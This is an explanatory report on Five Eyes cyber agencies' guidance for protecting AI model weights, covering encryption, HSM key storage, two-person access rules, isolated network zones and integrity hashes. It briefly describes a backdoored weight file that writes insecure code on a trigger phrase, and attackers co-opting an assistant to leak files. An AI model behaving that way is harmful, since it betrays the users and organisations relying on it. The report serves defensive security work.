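# What the Five Eyes cyber agencies recommend for protecting AI model weights

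## Model weights and the three joint documents

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture, the plan for how those numbers combine, can run the model. Between November 2023 and May 2025, the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom and their allies issued three joint documents on AI security: guidelines for building AI systems, a sheet on deploying them and a sheet on the data that goes into them. Much of the agencies' advice on protecting weights, such as encrypting them and limiting who can access them, also applies to any valuable file.

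Some critics of that approach think the weights of the most capable models need far stronger protection because foreign states will try to steal them. Others think guarding the file achieves less than it seems to, because outsiders can learn a good deal about a model by querying it and some developers let anyone download their weights anyway. To judge either criticism, readers need to know something about what a weight file is and how many copies of it exist.

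### What the file contains

To process a sentence, a neural network turns it into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the software runs many examples through the network and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction makes the output less wrong. This is why NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) calls weights "the learnable parameters of a deep neural network". When training ends, the developer saves the final weights.

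The file size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per weight. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the smaller file takes about 19 minutes to copy and the larger about four and a half hours.

A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original because the two are identical, and the thief avoids the expense of finding those weights. The thief still needs the architecture (often a short configuration file stored next to the weights), software to run the model, and enough suitable chips. The copy is only nearly as good as what the developer has, because the thief doesn't get later versions or the engineering that makes the model cheap to serve to millions of people. The thief also doesn't get any filters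 that the developer runs outside the model, which may be an advantage.

Weights also differ from most stolen goods in that the owner still has the original, so nothing looks missing. The owner also cannot recall the stolen copy or shut it off, the way a company can shut off a customer's account.

### Where the copies are

A model's weights exist in many places rather than in a single file. A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training the developer splits the weights across hundreds or thousands of chips in a cluster. Hardware in such a cluster fails often, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can resume. A checkpoint from late in the run is close to the finished model, so a thief might settle for it. Researchers also load checkpoints onto other machines to test them or to train variants.

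Developers store the finished weights and load them into the memory of every group of machines that answers users' queries, often in several data centres. Some developers also supply models that customers run on their own premises or in a private cloud. A full copy then sits on infrastructure the developer does not control, and its safety depends on the customer. The 2024 deployment sheet is mainly about this arrangement.

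Good security practice also adds copies, since the NSA and its partners advise deployers to archive an encrypted copy of each release of a model. The NCSC's 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development* call for access controls "in research and development as well as deployment". Controls are needed at both stages because a company can secure its public service and still leave checkpoints on a research file server that much of the staff can read.

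### Three ways to fail

Security specialists divide the protection of information into confidentiality, integrity and availability. All three apply to weights, and they call for different defences.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the weights. It fails when an intruder or an employee copies the file out of the company's systems, which security specialists call exfiltration. It can also partly fail without anyone copying the file. In the 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and its partners warn that attackers may reconstruct what a model does by sending it queries.

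Integrity means that nobody has altered the weights without permission. For example, an attacker might replace the file with a version that writes insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase and otherwise behaves normally. A cryptographic hash would reveal the change, which nobody would spot by looking at billions of numbers. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, and changing even one weight changes it. If the developer publishes the hash, or better, signs it digitally, a customer can compute it again and compare. A hash does not stop anyone from reading the file.

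Availability means the weights are accessible when needed. It fails if an intruder deletes or encrypts the stored copies and demands a ransom, because the service then cannot restart after its machines go down.

Backups are the obvious answer to ransomware, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. To address both risks, the 2024 deployment sheet recommends encrypting archive copies and storing the keys in a different place. A loss of confidentiality cannot be repaired, whereas one good backup can repair a loss of integrity or availability, at least going forward.

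### Encryption and where the key lives

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The threats it protects against depend on the state the data is in.

Encryption *at rest* protects stored data. Someone who steals the disk or copies the file from a backup server can't read the weights without the key. Encryption *in transit* protects data moving over a network, usually using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also secures web pages. It prevents someone who taps the connection between a storage system and a serving machine from learning anything useful about the weights.

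Weights are harder to encrypt while *in use*. The chip needs the actual weights to run the model, so they ordinarily sit unencrypted in its memory, where anyone with sufficient control of the machine can read them. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating directly on encrypted data, avoids this but is still far too slow for routine use with large models. Secure enclaves are more practical. The hardware isolates a region of memory, keeps its contents encrypted, and decrypts them only inside the protected boundary. Many enclaves can also prove to a remote system which software they are running, so the owner can withhold the key from a machine that someone has tampered with. In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the agencies recommend encrypting data at rest, in transit and in use, and using secure enclaves during processing.

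Once the weights are encrypted, protecting them depends on protecting the key. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and carries out cryptographic operations itself, so the most important keys never leave it. HSMs are slow and have little storage, which makes them impractical for encrypting a terabyte of weights directly, so organisations usually use two layers of keys. The organisation encrypts the weights with an ordinary key, has the HSM encrypt that key with a master key, and stores the encrypted key beside the file. When a serving machine starts up, it has the HSM decrypt the ordinary key, then uses that key to decrypt the weights and loads them.

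When the key to encrypted weights is kept in a hardware security module (HSM), an attacker who copies the storage system gets nothing usable. An attacker who takes over a serving machine has a much better chance of getting the weights, because that machine is allowed to request the key from the HSM and very likely already has the decrypted weights in memory. An HSM therefore leaves attackers fewer ways to get the weights, and how much it helps depends on how many machines and people can use it.

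### The agencies

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 signals-intelligence agreement between Britain and the United States, and its cyber security advice still comes partly from signals-intelligence agencies. In four of the five countries, the national cyber security centre is part of the agency that intercepts foreign communications. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, and the Canadian and New Zealand centres belong to similar agencies.

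Three US agencies with different roles signed all three documents. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and helps protect military and classified systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body, protects the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates intrusions.

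Within the NSA, the AI Security Center led the work on the 2024 and 2025 sheets. The NSA (2024) says it set up the center in September 2023 within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, its office for working with industry. The security writer Schneier, in *NSA AI Security Center*, quotes a report that the center was set up after an NSA study identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge.

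The NSA (2026) now calls the center the Super Intelligence Security Center, in a release of 20 October 2026. President Trump had signed an order on terminology three weeks earlier, on the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order directs executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order is almost certainly the reason for the new name, although the NSA gives none. The center's place within the agency has not changed.

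### The three documents

| | 2023 guidelines | 2024 deployment sheet | 2025 data sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | *AI Data Security* |
| Date | 27 November 2023 | 15 April 2024 | 22 May 2025 |
| Lead | UK NCSC, with US CISA | NSA's AI Security Center | NSA's AI Security Center |
| Length | 19 pages | 11 pages | 22 pages |
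| Signatories | 23 agencies from 18 countries | 7 agencies from all five partners | 6 agencies from four partners |

The 2023 guidelines came out less than four weeks after the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W's launch post for the NCSC, presents them as following from the summit's emphasis on "secure by design", the principle that developers should build security in from the beginning. The 23 signatories include three US agencies and, from outside the Five Eyes, agencies from France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Nigeria, Chile and Singapore. Seventeen outside organisations contributed, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the research institute RAND, so several of the companies with the most valuable weights contributed to the advice. Perhaps because it had to suit so many parties, the text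 is general. It covers the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, and mentions weights only in passing.

The NSA's center then expanded two parts of that text, on deployment and operation, into the 2024 deployment sheet. This is the shortest of the three documents and the most specific about weights, with recommendations under the heading "Protect model weights". It was also the center's first publication, and the NSA announced plans for a series on further topics, including data security, model security and incident response.

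The 2025 data sheet is the joint document on data security. Most of its 22 pages cover where training and input data came from, whether someone has poisoned it, and how it drifts over time. The sheet applies to weights mostly by extension, because a weight file is also data that an organisation has to store, move and process. The NSA (2025) lists the American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies as signatories. Canada's is not among them, and neither the sheet nor the NSA's announcement gives a reason.

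Strictly speaking, only the 2024 deployment sheet is a Five Eyes document, because it alone comes from all five partners and no other country. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Joint Guidance Published by Five Eyes on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) uses the label for that sheet. The label fits the other two documents only loosely, since thirteen more countries backed the 2023 guidelines and one of the five partners is missing from the 2025 data sheet.

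### Legal status

None of the three documents is binding. Akin Gump's *United States, UK, and others Unveil International Agreement on Keeping AI* (2023), a law firm's note, reports that one American official called the 2023 guidelines the "first detailed international agreement" on keeping AI safe from rogue actors, and adds that the agreement is nonbinding. CISA refers to "suggestions and mitigations" and describes the guidelines as a complement to the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the US government.

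The wording fits that status. In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies mostly describe a reader who already complies ("you apply", "you understand"). In the 2024 deployment sheet, they give instructions, but qualify them with phrases such as "as feasible" and tell organisations to adapt the measures to their own circumstances. No inspector checks compliance, and the documents set no penalty for ignoring them. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it did not do so here.

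The advice can still become binding if a customer writes parts of it into a contract. In the 2024 deployment sheet, the NSA and its partners suggest that deployers consider security requirements when they draw up contracts for AI products. A supplier who signs such a contract must provide the controls it specifies, but the agencies take on no obligation to either party. They issue all three documents "as is", the two NSA-led sheets expressly without warranties. In the 2023 guidelines, they also disclaim liability for any loss from using the information, except where the law requires otherwise, so a company that follows every recommendation and still loses its weights has no claim under these documents.

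## Why the agencies say weights matter, and whom they address

The three documents are voluntary, so the agencies must persuade readers that weights are worth protecting. Their argument is brief. Most of it is in one paragraph near the end of the 2024 deployment sheet, and it concerns the money and effort that go into producing weights. That reason applies mainly to developers, but the sheet is for organisations that run a model somebody else developed.

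### How the agencies describe weights

In the 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and its partners treat a model as one asset among many. They expect an organisation to understand the value of its AI-related assets, including models, data, prompts, software, documentation, logs, and assessments of a model's unsafe capabilities. It should also know where these assets are, track their versions, and be able to restore a good copy after a compromise. Some assets matter because they "represent significant investment" and others because access to them helps an attacker. Logs, for example, cost almost nothing to produce, but the agencies want organisations to treat them as sensitive.

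The word "weights" appears three times in the guidelines, each time about a different problem. The agencies warn that an attacker who acquires a model's weights may be able to reconstruct what the model does or the data it learned from. They recommend that developers share hashes or signatures of weight files as soon as training ends, so that customers can check what they receive. They also advise anyone importing another organisation's weights to treat the file as untrusted code, because some file formats for weights can hold program instructions as well as numbers, and just loading the file could let an attacker run software on the importer's machine.

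The guidelines also use the phrase "high value targets", which refers to AI systems as a whole rather than to weights specifically. In a passage on threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system and how, the agencies say that some threats may grow as attackers come to see AI systems as valuable and as AI makes new automated attacks possible. They add that the kind of data in a system may affect how attractive it is to attackers. By that measure, a small model that handles medical records could be a more attractive target than a large one that handles no sensitive data.

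Less than five months later, in the 2024 deployment sheet, the NSA and its partners were much more direct. They called weights "a particularly critical component to protect" because they "uniquely represent the result of many costly and challenging prerequisites". Those prerequisites are large amounts of computing, collected and processed training data that may be sensitive, and improvements to the algorithms. The sheet's closing list of important measures includes limiting access to the weights, "as they are the essence of the AI system".

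The word "uniquely" is probably there because only the weights combine the data, computing and methods used in training. Someone who steals only the training data or only the training code still needs the computers, as well as the methods or data they didn't steal.

The 2025 data sheet does not use the word "weights". The NSA and its partners instead write "model parameters", which covers the same numbers, and they use the term only three times. Two of these uses are in advice about data. The agencies advise readers to verify the datasets they use in any later training step that affects model parameters, and to clean the data before any process that adjusts them. The third use is about protecting the parameters themselves from tampering during training.

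In the 2025 sheet, the agencies use "a critical component" to mean the data that goes into an AI system. This emphasis on data is reasonable given the sheet's subject. But the sheet, the newest of the three documents, warns that an attacker can corrupt a model's parameters without warning that an attacker might copy them.

### The label "high-value asset"

None of the three documents uses the term "high-value asset", though it would be a natural shorthand for all this. The closest phrases in the 2024 deployment sheet are "highly valuable targets", for AI capabilities in general, and "high-value environments", for the places where readers run their systems.

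The shorthand can mislead American readers in particular, because High Value Asset is a formal designation in the US government. The programme dates from 2015. Its rules, as Mulvaney set them out in *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies* (2018), a memo from the White House budget office, let an agency designate federal information or a federal information system on any of three grounds:

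- The information is of high value to the government or its adversaries.
- The agency could not perform its essential functions in time without it.
- It serves a critical function in keeping the civilian government as a whole secure.

Once an asset is designated, the agency must report it to the Department of Homeland Security, have assessors examine it, and plan how to fix what they find. If the agency decides not to fix a weakness, its head must sign a letter accepting the risk. According to CISA's *High Value Asset Program Management Office*, every designated system needs an assessment at least once every three years, and CISA leads the assessment when it ranks the system as critical to both the agency and the nation.

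Weights on a private developer's own servers ordinarily fall outside the programme because they are neither federal information nor part of a federal system. A civilian agency that runs a licensed model could perhaps designate the system that hosts the model, even if a contractor operates that system for the agency. The agency would still need one of the three grounds for designation, which do not include the cost of training the model.

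The High Value Asset designation does not apply to national security systems, which Mulvaney describes as including those critical to military, intelligence and cryptologic operations. Their owners follow separate rules from the Committee on National Security Systems and from defence and intelligence bodies. The NSA wrote the 2024 deployment sheet mainly for a group that includes these owners, so the formal label fits that sheet especially badly. Citing the joint guidance as proof that weights are High Value Assets implies reporting duties and regular assessments that the agencies never mention there.

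### Investment, intellectual property and misuse

The remark about costly prerequisites is related to an older concern about intellectual property. The NSA and its partners mention attackers with a history of stealing sensitive information and intellectual property in the introduction to the 2024 deployment sheet. At the end, they write that the recommended steps help protect an organisation's "intellectual property, models, and data from theft or misuse". Governments have talked about the theft of chip designs and drug formulas in the same way for decades.

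The agencies recognise in the 2023 guidelines that weights can also reveal the data they were trained on. For many deployers, this is a stronger reason to protect weights than the price of computing. For example, a company might license a model and train it further on its own engineering documents. It has paid for only a small fraction of the total computing, but the adapted weights may reveal something about documents that exist nowhere outside the company.

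The agencies explain misuse the least. In the 2024 sheet, they warn that attackers may try to "co-opt deployed AI systems and apply them to malicious ends". Co-opting a deployed system means taking over one that the victim is running, for instance to make a company's assistant send confidential files to an outsider. This differs from copying the weights and running the model elsewhere, and the agencies do not describe what an attacker might do with such a copy. In the 2023 guidelines, they ask providers to prevent malicious use of their systems but give no examples.

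The agencies do not argue in any of the three documents that a stolen model could be dangerous in itself because it is good at breaking into computers. The 2023 guidelines come closest. In them, the NCSC and its partners ask readers to consider the effects on "wider society" if an AI component is compromised or behaves unexpectedly. They count information about "potentially unsafe capabilities" among an organisation's assets, and their reading list includes a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic AI risks. They also mention that AI is useful for automated attacks, but only as a reason why AI systems will face more threats. Readers would have to combine these remarks themselves to make the case that some weights are dangerous to lose.

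How much security makes sense depends on why the weights matter. If a theft wastes the owner's investment, the owner bears most of the loss and can compare it with the price of better protection. The 2024 deployment sheet fits this case because the agencies tell an organisation to keep its AI system within its own risk tolerance. If a thief uses the stolen model to attack other people, those people bear most of the loss, so the owner's risk tolerance is a poor guide.

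Suppose a theft would cost the developer $50 million in lost business and cost everyone else $500 million in damage from attacks. A security measure that lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points is worth $5 million to the developer and $55 million to everyone, including the developer. If the measure costs $20 million, a developer that counts only its own losses will reject it. These figures are invented, but the same gap appears whenever outsiders bear much of the harm, and readers would not see it from an argument about investment and intellectual property.

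### The June 2026 statement

Leaving out a stolen model's offensive abilities was easier to defend in April 2024 than it is now. In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities. CBS News reported in *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* that this announcement had already drawn attention to AI-enhanced hacking when the Five Eyes agencies issued their own warning.

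The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) is dated 22 June and carries the names of senior cyber officials from all five countries. They expect frontier models, the most capable of their time, to transform attack and defence, and write that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They warn that AI is already shortening the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it, and that organisations that patch slowly will be more exposed.

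The officials advise boards and executives to expose fewer systems to outside connections, patch faster, deal with systems that no longer get security updates, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledge that none of this is new. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) adds reactions from two security-company executives, who also discuss the threat from AI-driven attacks and the need to defend against them.

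The statement contains nothing about weights or model theft. The agencies do say that a frontier model greatly improves its user's ability to attack. It follows that whoever steals the model's weights gains that ability too, beyond the developer's control, but the agencies do not draw this conclusion.

The statement's intended readers probably explain why it doesn't single out model weights. Almost every board that reads it will have to defend against AI-assisted attacks, but very few have a frontier model to protect. Still, it also addresses "leaders across industry – including vendors", who presumably include the companies that build these models. Those companies could use the advice on isolating systems and restricting access to protect their stored weights, but the NSA and its partners give no reason to guard weights more closely than a payroll system.

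### The intended readers

The 2023 guidelines address the widest audience of the three. They are for "providers of any systems that use artificial intelligence", whether the provider built the system from scratch or on top of someone else's tools. The NCSC and its partners define a provider as any person or organisation, including a public body, that builds an AI system or commissions one and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A start-up that builds a legal research tool on a rented model is a provider, and so is the company that trained the model.

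The agencies concentrated on providers because users often cannot see enough of a system, or lack the expertise, to judge its risks. They want whoever supplies an AI component to take responsibility for the security of people further down the supply chain, and to tell them about any risk the supplier cannot remove. The agencies also urge data scientists, managers and others to read the guidelines, but the duties fall mostly on the supplier.

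The 2024 deployment sheet shifts the focus to the customer. The NSA and its partners say their advice applies most to organisations that run externally developed AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. They say it does not apply to organisations that only use AI systems that others have deployed. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) also describes the subject as externally developed systems.

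In its own press release, the NSA was more specific, writing that the sheet should support owners of national security systems and companies in the defence industrial base, which supply the military. It added that others could use the advice if they were bringing AI into a "managed environment", a phrase it did not define. This focus on defence customers may help explain why the sheet, which has the most advice on weights, includes measures such as two-person control that an ordinary business would find burdensome.

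The 2025 data sheet is for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. Among these, the NSA and its partners name defence companies, owners of national security systems, civilian federal agencies, and owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* lists the same four groups. The NSA's announcement again emphasises defence most, singling out system owners and administrators in the Department of Defense, and it also includes organisations that are only planning to adopt AI.

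Later joint guidance is still written for organisations that adopt AI. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which introduces joint advice on supply chains, is for organisations that develop AI or incorporate it into their systems. The following month, the NSA (2026) announced that it had joined an Australian-led group in publishing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*.

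### Four organisations and the documents that fit them

How these descriptions apply depends on who built the model and who runs it. The table shows roughly how they apply to four kinds of organisation.

| Organisation | 2023 guidelines | 2024 deployment sheet | 2025 data sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Yes, as a provider | Not for models it built itself | Yes, on filtering training data |
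| Defence contractor hosting a licensed model | Yes, if it builds its own system on the model | Yes, as a main reader | Yes, by name |
| Hospital using a model over the internet | Only if it offers an AI tool under its own name | No | Yes, as critical infrastructure |
| Cloud company hosting another firm's weights | Yes, if it offers the AI service under its own name | Probably, if it also operates the model | Partly, for storing and processing data |

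A frontier developer that trains a model and sells access to it is a provider under any reading of the 2023 guidelines. The guidelines apply to it from design to operation, so they cover the checkpoints on its research machines as well as the finished weights. But they contain only those three mentions of weights.

The 2024 deployment sheet is less useful to developers, because the NSA and its partners wrote it for organisations running systems "designed and developed by another entity". They refer readers to the 2023 guidelines for design and development, and mention the developer mainly as a supplier from whom the customer should demand a threat model. Developers can still use the sheet's controls, because encrypting or isolating a weight file works the same way regardless of who trained the model.

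In the 2025 data sheet, the NSA and its partners do address companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. They want these companies to make every effort to filter out malicious and inaccurate training data, and ideally to show customers evidence that the filtering works. They concede that nobody can yet prescribe an exact method. For protecting the finished weights from theft, the sheet offers only general advice on storing and encrypting data. By contrast, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which is US guidance, is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents.

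A defence contractor that licenses a model and runs it on its own servers is close to the reader the NSA had in mind in 2024. It holds a full copy of the weights, it did not build the model, and its work interests foreign intelligence services. It also belongs to a group that the agencies name in the 2025 data sheet. If it turns the model into a product it sells, such as a logistics planner for the army, it also becomes a provider, and the 2023 guidelines apply.

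The agencies' advice fits this contractor better than their main reason for protecting weights does. The developer paid for the computing and the algorithms, so it would suffer most of the commercial loss if the weights leaked. The contractor is more likely to protect the weights because of its contract with the developer, the sensitive material it used to adapt the model, and the danger that an intruder will alter a model that military users depend on. The contract could also make the contractor liable for the developer's loss.

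A hospital whose doctors use a model over the internet has no weights to protect, because the vendor or the vendor's cloud supplier holds them. The agencies expressly exclude this kind of use from the 2024 deployment sheet. If the hospital builds its own triage tool on the vendor's model and puts it into service, it becomes a provider under the 2023 guidelines, but the most relevant advice is still about data. For example, the NCSC and its partners suggest that a system should make users log in and confirm before they send potentially sensitive information to an outside service.

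The 2025 data sheet suits the hospital best, because hospitals count as critical infrastructure in the United States. The NSA and its partners use healthcare as an example when they discuss data drift, the gradual change that makes incoming data unlike the data a model trained on. They want high-stakes users to monitor both the model's performance and the incoming data, so that they catch drift before it affects patients. The hospital can do nothing about theft of the weights except ask about the vendor's security before signing. If it instead downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone have the weights, and ran it on its own machines, it would be a deployer and the 2024 sheet would apply. Keeping the original weights secret would then achieve little. It would be much more important to check them for tampering and protect any version trained on patient records.

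**A cloud company** is the hardest to classify, because hosting another firm's weights can mean at least two things. In one case, the company runs an externally developed model in data centres it controls and sells its own customers access to it. The 2024 deployment sheet fits this case reasonably well. The agencies mention on-premises and private-cloud systems rather than public cloud services, but they call the advice "most applicable" to those settings, which doesn't exclude others. If the company sells the service under its own name, it is probably also a provider as the 2023 guidelines use the term.

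The company may instead only rent out machines on which a developer or customer runs the model. The tenant then deploys the AI system, and the 2024 sheet is for the tenant if somebody else built the model. But the cloud company's administrators may control the hardware that holds the weights, so a dishonest or careless administrator could undo the tenant's precautions. The 2025 data sheet covers systems "running on premises or in the cloud", but its recommendations are for the owners of those systems.

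For such split arrangements, the NSA and its partners advise deployers to identify who is responsible for what, which they call especially important when an organisation manages its IT environment separately from its AI system. They do not say which duties should fall to the host, so a tenant that wants the host to keep its own staff away from the weights, or to report an intrusion within a day, has to put those terms in the contract.

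## The recommended controls for weights, one by one

In the 2024 deployment sheet, the NSA and its partners mention weights in five recommendations, which cover restricting access, encrypting stored files, hardening interfaces, protecting hardware and isolating storage. In the 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and its partners mention weights in two recommendations, both about whether a weight file is genuine and safe to load. Those guidelines recommend little more than access controls, separate environments and "standard cyber security best practices" to protect the file from theft. The other controls in the table don't mention weights, but they apply because weights are part of a model or because weights are data.

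| Control | Where the agencies recommend it | Attack it hinders | Does the text name weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged users only, under a two-person rule | 2024 | A dishonest employee, or an outsider with one stolen login | Yes |
| Access by role or attribute | 2024; access controls in general in 2023 and 2025 | Misuse of permissions that are too broad | No, "the AI model" |
| Phishing-resistant login | 2024 | Theft of passwords and one-time codes | No |
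| Dedicated administrator workstations | 2024 | Malware on an administrator's everyday computer | No |
| Encryption at rest, with keys in an HSM | 2024; encryption of data in 2025 | Copying from a disk or backup | Yes, in 2024 |
| Encryption in transit | 2024 and 2025 | Tapping a network connection | No |
| Isolated storage | 2024; separate environments in 2023 | Moving from the office network to the weights | Yes, in 2024 |
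| Hardware protections | 2024 | Leaks through radio signals, timing or power use | Yes |
| Interfaces that return little data | 2024; query controls in 2023 | Learning about the model by querying it | Yes, in 2024 |
| Hashes and signatures | All three | Swapping or altering the file | Yes, in 2023 |
| Tamper-proof archive | 2024; offline backups in 2023 | Ransomware and sabotage | No, "the AI model" |
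| Inspecting imported files before use | 2023 and 2024 | Malicious code inside a weight file | Yes, in 2023 |
| Logging and detection of odd behaviour | 2024; logging in 2023 | Theft by insiders, slow intrusions | No |
| Emergency disconnection | 2024 | An attack in progress | No, "AI models" |
| Secure deletion | 2024 and 2025 | Recovering leftover copies | No, "models" in 2024 |
| Secure enclaves | 2025 | Reading or altering data during processing | No |
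| Certified storage devices | 2025 | Breaking into a stolen drive | No |

### Who can reach the weights

The NSA and its partners suggest an access control system that lets only a set of privileged users access the weights, under two-person control and two-person integrity. They don't define either term, but both are used in the military handling of cryptographic keys, where nobody may be alone with the material and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Roughly, two-person control applies to carrying out an operation, and two-person integrity to storing and handling the material.

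Software can enforce the rule for a file. One administrator asks to read the weights, a second approves the request, and the storage system opens the file for a limited time. Many HSMs can similarly require two or three people to present their own smart cards before a key can be used.

The two-person rule hinders both a single dishonest employee and an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. It is less effective against misuse of a server's access. A server has to load the weights whenever it restarts, without waiting for two people to approve it, so its own account needs standing permission to read them. Anyone who can change the software on that server can use that permission. The agencies want all code kept in a version control system so that only validated code runs, but they don't ask for a second person to approve changes to it. An organisation that takes the two-person rule seriously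 would probably have to add that requirement.

The agencies also recommend limiting who can access the weights, using role-based access control or, "where feasible", attribute-based access control, which they prefer. Under a role-based system, anyone with the model engineer role can read the weights from any machine at any hour. An attribute-based system also checks other facts, such as whether the engineer is using a company workstation, is inside the building, and has an open maintenance request. A thief with the engineer's password would fail most of those checks.

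The agencies also recommend phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. Many companies send staff a six-digit code, but a fake login page can capture the code and pass it to the real site within seconds. A hardware security key prevents this because its signature is tied to the site's address, so a signature made for the fake page doesn't work on the real one. They also recommend that administrators do privileged work on dedicated workstations. These typically have no email or open web browsing, the two easiest ways to get malware onto an administrator's computer.

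Here, only the suggestion that the two-person rule should apply to weights is specific to AI. A 2024 edition of the NCSC's *Machine learning principles* also mentions two-person controls, but only "where necessary", in a list of general good practice for the machines on which developers build models.

### Where the file sits

The NSA and its partners recommend encrypting the weights at rest and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) "for later on-demand decryption". They also tell deployers to "aggressively isolate weight storage", for example in a protected storage vault, a highly restricted zone, or an HSM.

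The agencies do not define the vault, but presumably they mean a storage service with its own access rules and logs, separate from the file servers that staff use every day. They do cite a standard that defines the highly restricted zone, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Baseline security requirements for network security zones* (2021).

That standard divides a network into zones and allows traffic between them only at controlled crossing points. The internet is the public zone, which the Canadian agency assumes to be extremely hostile. The zones behind it are, in order, a public access zone for web servers and email gateways, an operations zone for ordinary office computers, a restricted zone for critical databases, and the highly restricted zone. A request from the internet has to cross all the other zones to reach the highly restricted one.

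The standard has several dozen requirements for a highly restricted zone. Some that matter for a weight file are:

- The zone has no direct connection to the internet.
- Administrators can manage its equipment only from a separate management zone.
- Every connection within the zone is authenticated, and the zone's owner approves each change before anyone makes it.
- Every critical machine has its own intrusion detection, and all machines keep audit logs.

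These measures would make it hard for an attacker to reach the weights from an infected office laptop. But the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that network security gives limited protection against attackers who come in through a valid application interface. It also still expects some malicious traffic inside the zone, coming from system staff or compromised applications. A deployer that builds the zone therefore still needs the controls on people and queries.

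The standard's scope suits some of the 2024 sheet's main readers less well. It covers Canadian government systems up to a level called Protected B, which the Canadian agency describes as partially sensitive. Classified systems need extra design work, and the agency asks their owners to contact it for advice. A defence contractor with a model adapted on secret documents could therefore meet every published requirement for the zone and still fall short. The agency's version for cloud networks (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2023) has the same limit and would suit a deployer that uses a private cloud.

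### Why the HSM holds the key

The third example, "using an HSM", reads as if the weights themselves could be stored in the device. That makes little sense for a large model, because HSMs are slow and have little storage. A 140-gigabyte weight file is more than four billion times the size of a 256-bit key.

An HSM that decrypted a hypothetical 50 megabytes a second would need about 47 minutes for the file. An ordinary server processor with built-in encryption instructions could do it in a minute or two.

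Even a huge, fast HSM would not help much, though, because it can't run the model. AI chips do the arithmetic, so the HSM would have to send them all 140 gigabytes every time a server started, and from then on the weights would be outside the HSM. Storing only the key in the HSM protects the stored file nearly as well at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The NSA and its partners probably also mean this. The two other times they mention an HSM, it holds encryption keys or hash values. A literal reading could still work for a very small model, such as a fraud classifier of a few hundred kilobytes, and the sheet covers machine learning of every size.

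### Hardware and interfaces

The NSA and its partners recommend hardware protections for weight storage "as feasible", and give two examples. One is disabling communication features that the hardware doesn't need. They don't name specific features, but wireless adapters, USB ports and unused network sockets are obvious candidates, since someone could use any of them to break in or to copy the weights out of the building.

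The other example is protection against emanations and side channels. Electronic equipment emits radio signals and sound as it runs, and its power use varies with the calculation. An attacker who measures these signals, or times the operations, can sometimes work out the secret numbers involved. Defences include shielded rooms, filtered power lines, software whose timing does not depend on the secret numbers, and not sharing a machine with untrusted users.

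The agencies attach this advice to storage, which is a little odd because a disk that holds an encrypted file has little to leak. The chips that run the model and the processor that handles the decrypted key are more promising targets, so a deployer should read the advice as covering them too. A separate recommendation does cover this hardware by advising deployers to follow vendors' notices and install patches for processors, AI chips and memory.

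The agencies want deployers to make it harder for an adversary to extract the weights through interfaces. This could mean the storage interface, which gives authorised machines the weight file, or the query interface, which gives users the model's answers. The phrase "interfaces for accessing model weights" sounds like the storage interface, but the agencies' example applies to the query interface. They recommend returning only the data that a task requires "to inhibit model inversion", a term that strictly refers to recovering training data rather than weights.

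For example, an image classifier could return only the label "truck" instead of a probability to six decimal places for each of a thousand labels. A patient attacker can learn much more about the model from the probabilities. The NCSC suggests setting the level of detail by type of user, so that a maintenance engineer sees the probabilities and an ordinary user sees only the label. It adds that some attacks work with only the label, although they are harder.

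### Checking that the weights are the right ones

The 2023 guidelines from the NCSC and its partners recommend hashes or signatures for checkpoints as well as finished weights. Developers restart training from checkpoints, so if somebody alters one halfway through a run, the final model will be damaged too, and checking the final file's hash won't reveal the change.

Signatures are stronger than hashes alone when an attacker controls the place where customers download the file. The attacker could replace both the weights and the published hash, but would need the developer's private signing key to forge a signature. This is why the guidelines include a reminder that good key management is essential.

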